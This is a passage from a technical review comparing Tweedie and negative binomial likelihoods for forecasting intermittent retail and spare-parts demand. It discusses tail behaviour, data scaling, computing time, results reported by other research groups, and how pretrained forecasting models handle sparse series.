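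The second recursion in TWEES improved its forecasts in preliminary tests, and may also explain some or all of its advantage on TinyM5. An exact comparison would need a negative binomial with two recursions. This is possible because the negative binomial's two parameters can match any combination of mean and probability of zero for which the distribution is overdispersed.

The two models with Gaussian forecast distributions ranked between 8th and 11th at the 50%, 75% and 83.5% levels on every dataset. One of them tied for the third-lowest loss on Pasta at the 97.5% level, so the Gaussian was weak here mainly in the middle of the distribution. A symmetric distribution misplaces the median of skewed demand, as the Gaussian network did on car parts.

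Damato and colleagues also forecast the whole Pasta hierarchy of 118 products, four brands and total sales. Using TWEES for the products instead of ordinary exponential smoothing lowered the average loss from 0.510 to 0.421 at the median and from 0.060 to 0.052 at the 99.5% level. They then adjusted the forecasts so the products add up to the brands and the brands to the total. The best adjustment further lowered the loss at the median to 0.413, but raised it at the 99.5% level to 0.057. A shop that needs product forecasts only for safety stock may do better without this adjustment.

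### Does the Tweedie win because of longer tails?

Damato and colleagues suggest in the Gaussian-process study that the Tweedie's advantage "might be due to" its ability to extend its tails, and in the neural-network study they attribute it to "flexible tails". But their parameter estimates make longer tails an unlikely explanation, at least for the Gaussian processes.

At equal mean and variance, the Tweedie is more skewed than the negative binomial only if its power ρ is above 2 − *p*, but most of the fitted powers were below 1.4. At ρ = 1.1, a typical value, *p* must be above 0.9, so the Tweedie has the longer tail only if the variance is less than 1.11 times the mean. At ρ = 1.4, the limit is 1.67 times the mean. For products with clearly overdispersed demand, the fitted Tweedie distributions therefore have shorter tails than negative binomials with the same mean and variance.

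The typical fit had ρ near 1.1 and φ near 1, for demand divided by its positive median. For a product with a median positive demand of 4 units and a mean demand of 2 units per period, these parameters imply an average of 0.6 orders per period and a mean order size of 3.4 units. The standard deviation of order size is only a third of its mean.

| Mean 2, variance 7.5 | Tweedie, ρ = 1.1 | Negative binomial |
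|---|---|---|
| Zero mass | 55% | 38% |
| Skewness | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 99% quantile, in whole units | 11 | 12 |

The Tweedie describes many empty periods and otherwise orders of similar size. Its quantile is slightly lower than the negative binomial's.

Fitted models need not have the same variance, so either could have the higher quantiles in practice. In the twelve-week example, maximum likelihood gives the negative binomial a 99% quantile of 25 units and the Tweedie with ρ = 1.5 a 99% quantile of 22. The negative binomial has to raise its variance more than the Tweedie does to fit the empty weeks, which lengthens its upper tail. If real products behave like this, the Tweedie may perform better because its tail is shorter.

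The September benchmark gives this idea some support. One of its models forecasts with the beta-negative binomial, which has a longer tail. At the 99.5% level, this model beat NEGBINES on Auto, with 0.041 against 0.045, but lost on Pasta, RAF and TinyM5, where it scored 0.143 against 0.101. The longer tail did not help consistently, although the model also updates its parameters differently from NEGBINES.

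The negative binomial's 99% quantile is too low if demand exceeds it in more than 1% of periods, and too high if demand exceeds it in fewer. The quantile loss alone cannot show which error occurred, because it rises in both cases. The calibration plots in the Gaussian-process study include the Tweedie model, which was close to the right level on Auto and M5, but they omit the negative binomial model.

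### Scaling and other explanations

The evidence is strongest for scaling. Damato and colleagues could rescale the data for the Tweedie Gaussian process but not for the negative binomial one. The table shows results for the Tweedie process with and without scaling, and for the negative binomial process.

| 99% quantile | Negative binomial | Tweedie, scaled data | Tweedie, unscaled data |
|---|---|---|---|
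| M5 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| Online retail | 3.22 | 2.98 | 3.39 |
| Auto | 2.45 | 2.56 | 2.80 |
| Carparts | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.73 |
| RAF | 2.21 | 2.09 | 2.43 |

Without scaling, the Tweedie lost to the negative binomial at the 99% level on all five datasets, so its wins at that level depended on scaling, which only makes the model easier to fit. At the 80% to 95% levels on M5, the unscaled Tweedie still beat the negative binomial by 1% to 2%, so scaling does not explain all of its wins.

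The unscaled comparison puts the Tweedie at a disadvantage, because the negative binomial model has a built-in scale. Its random function determines *r* rather than the mean, so with *p* = 0.2 the function needs to reach only 7.5 for a mean of 30 units, whereas the Tweedie's function must reach 30. A negative binomial model with a separate scale factor for its mean might improve too. For now, the Tweedie has the practical advantage of being easy to rescale, and a forecaster who doesn't rescale it should expect to lose the benefit at the 99% level.

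Scaling could also matter in the neural networks, because returning a forecast to the original units changes the shape of the negative binomial but not that of the Tweedie. DLinear receives only the scaled history, so it has little information to correct the shape with. Giving both heads the scale factor as an input would show whether scaling matters.

In the Gaussian processes, the Tweedie's variance also grows faster with the mean than the negative binomial's. If the mean grows tenfold, the Tweedie's standard deviation grows by a factor 12% larger than the negative binomial's at ρ = 1.1 and 58% larger at ρ = 1.4. The effect is small for the typical fit but could be large for some products. It cannot explain the neural-network results, because those networks output separate values of both *r* and *p* for every period.

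The Tweedie's second peak is another possible explanation. The hurdle-shifted negative binomial can also have one, and with TiDE it improved the 99% quantile on all five datasets. With DLinear, it improved that quantile only on M5, while the Tweedie did so on all five. A second peak may help, but the results with DLinear need some other explanation.

Rounding probably explains little at the 99% level, because it moves a quantile by at most half a unit. For whole-number demand, expected quantile loss is linear between neighbouring whole numbers, so a fractional forecast cannot beat the better of the two whole numbers beside it. Whole-number data may also have lowered the fitted powers, but the forecasts used those powers either way.

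### Computing time

For Gaussian processes, the extra computing time the Tweedie needs depends on the length of the series. Training and forecasting took 0.20 seconds per series with either likelihood on Auto. On RAF, they took 0.30 seconds with the Tweedie and 0.22 with the negative binomial. On M5, the Tweedie took almost a second longer per series. Running all 29,003 M5 series one after another on one laptop processor would take about 17 hours with the Tweedie and 10 with the negative binomial. The series are independent, so using more processors would reduce both times in proportion.

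The distribution head had little effect on the neural networks' running times, but TiDE and DLinear took about a tenth as long as the Tweedie Gaussian process. They were also more accurate at most quantiles, although the Gaussian process was competitive at the 99% level. For a large catalogue, a small global network is therefore a better starting point than thousands of local Gaussian processes.

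### Evidence from other groups

No other research group appears to have compared the full Tweedie with the negative binomial on intermittent demand. The three studies also share datasets and some code, so they are not independent confirmations. Two works from 2026 make similar enough comparisons to be useful.

Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, compared 38 methods on spare parts from a logistics company in Singapore, the RAF parts and a monthly sample of M5. One method, DeepAR with a Tweedie output, was unstable on the RAF data, and the authors excluded that run in their audit. Together with LightGBM's failure on M5, this suggests that numerical instability is a real drawback of the Tweedie in large models.

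*Comparing local and global forecasting models on highly intermittent time series in manufacturing* (Mścisz, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, uses 1,200 weekly series from a label producer. On average, 91% of weeks had zero demand. LightGBM with the Tweedie loss and ρ = 1.5 beat three local methods for intermittent demand, but on average it did not beat a forecast of zero for every week. For total demand over 13 weeks, its error was 23% lower than the zero forecast's.

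In the same thesis, DeepAR with a negative binomial head failed to learn. In the last test period, it forecast about 53 units a week for every product, although the median week with demand had 26,000. The Tweedie model and DeepAR have almost nothing in common apart from the data, so the comparison doesn't show that the Tweedie likelihood is better. Mścisz scored only point forecasts, so the thesis provides no evidence about quantiles.

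### Pretrained models

A pretrained forecasting model is a large network trained on a huge collection of series so that users can apply it to new series without further training. It usually outputs quantiles directly, so a forecaster would not have to choose between the Tweedie and the negative binomial. Damato and colleagues left these models to future work, but three studies from September and October 2026 tested them on intermittent series.

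Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested Google's TimesFM-3 on simulated series that it could not have seen in training. In their intermittent series, demand occurs in 30% of periods, and its size is one plus a Poisson count with mean 4. TimesFM-3 had no advantage over simple benchmarks computed from the history. This is unsurprising, because the process that generates the demand never changes and a forecaster needs only past demand.

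TimesFM-3 outputs only the 10% to 90% quantiles, which is a more serious limit for stock control. In the simulated series, the true 90% quantile is 6 units and the 99% quantile is 9. A shop that needs the 99% quantile has to extend the forecast itself, using a distribution such as the negative binomial or Tweedie.

Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, tested whether 12 pretrained models can predict which periods will have demand. They ranked the 64 periods of each test window by the model's point forecast and scored the ranking so that 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On M5, a simple reference such as the seasonal pattern of past sales scored 0.043. The best pretrained model scored 0.056, and the median model was slightly below the reference. No model beat the reference by more than 0.031 on any of the five datasets.

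Part of the problem is that seven of the models use the median as their point forecast. The median is zero whenever the probability of demand is below 50%, so the forecast is the same for a 1% chance of demand as for a 49% chance. The models' internal numbers contain more information. Schoess and von Wangenheim trained a simple linear classifier on those numbers, and it ranked the periods better than the model's own forecast in 29 of 30 cases. A natural next experiment would be to train a negative binomial or Tweedie head on the same numbers.

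Chin and colleagues measured how such forecasts affect stock. On the Singapore parts, two versions of Amazon's pretrained model Chronos-Bolt ranked second and third for accuracy, behind a weighted moving average. But across all 38 methods, the share of customer orders filled completely tended to be lower with more accurate methods (rank correlation −0.555). It was 54% with an earlier version of TimesFM and 86% with Croston's method, one of the least accurate.

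Much of this reversal comes from how much stock each method held. Chin and colleagues gave every method the same safety factor, so methods whose forecasts were too high held more stock. Croston's method held almost four times as much as TimesFM. When each method received its own cost-optimal safety factor, the correlation shrank to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. On the M5 sample, where zeros were rare in the test period, more accurate methods gave better service. The reversal is a reason to avoid forecasts that are too low on average, but not a reason to prefer inaccurate ones.

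Chin and colleagues traced some of the low forecasts to scaling. Chronos-2, another pretrained model, subtracts the average of each series and divides by its standard deviation, and zeros dominate both figures for a part with sparse demand. Calculating both from only the non-zero values removed nearly all of the bias without retraining. The share of periods with demand in which stock could cover all of it rose on average from 77.5% to 92.0%, while the forecast error rose by 14%. The share of complete orders rose from 54% to 63%, still well below the share under Croston's method, which held more stock.
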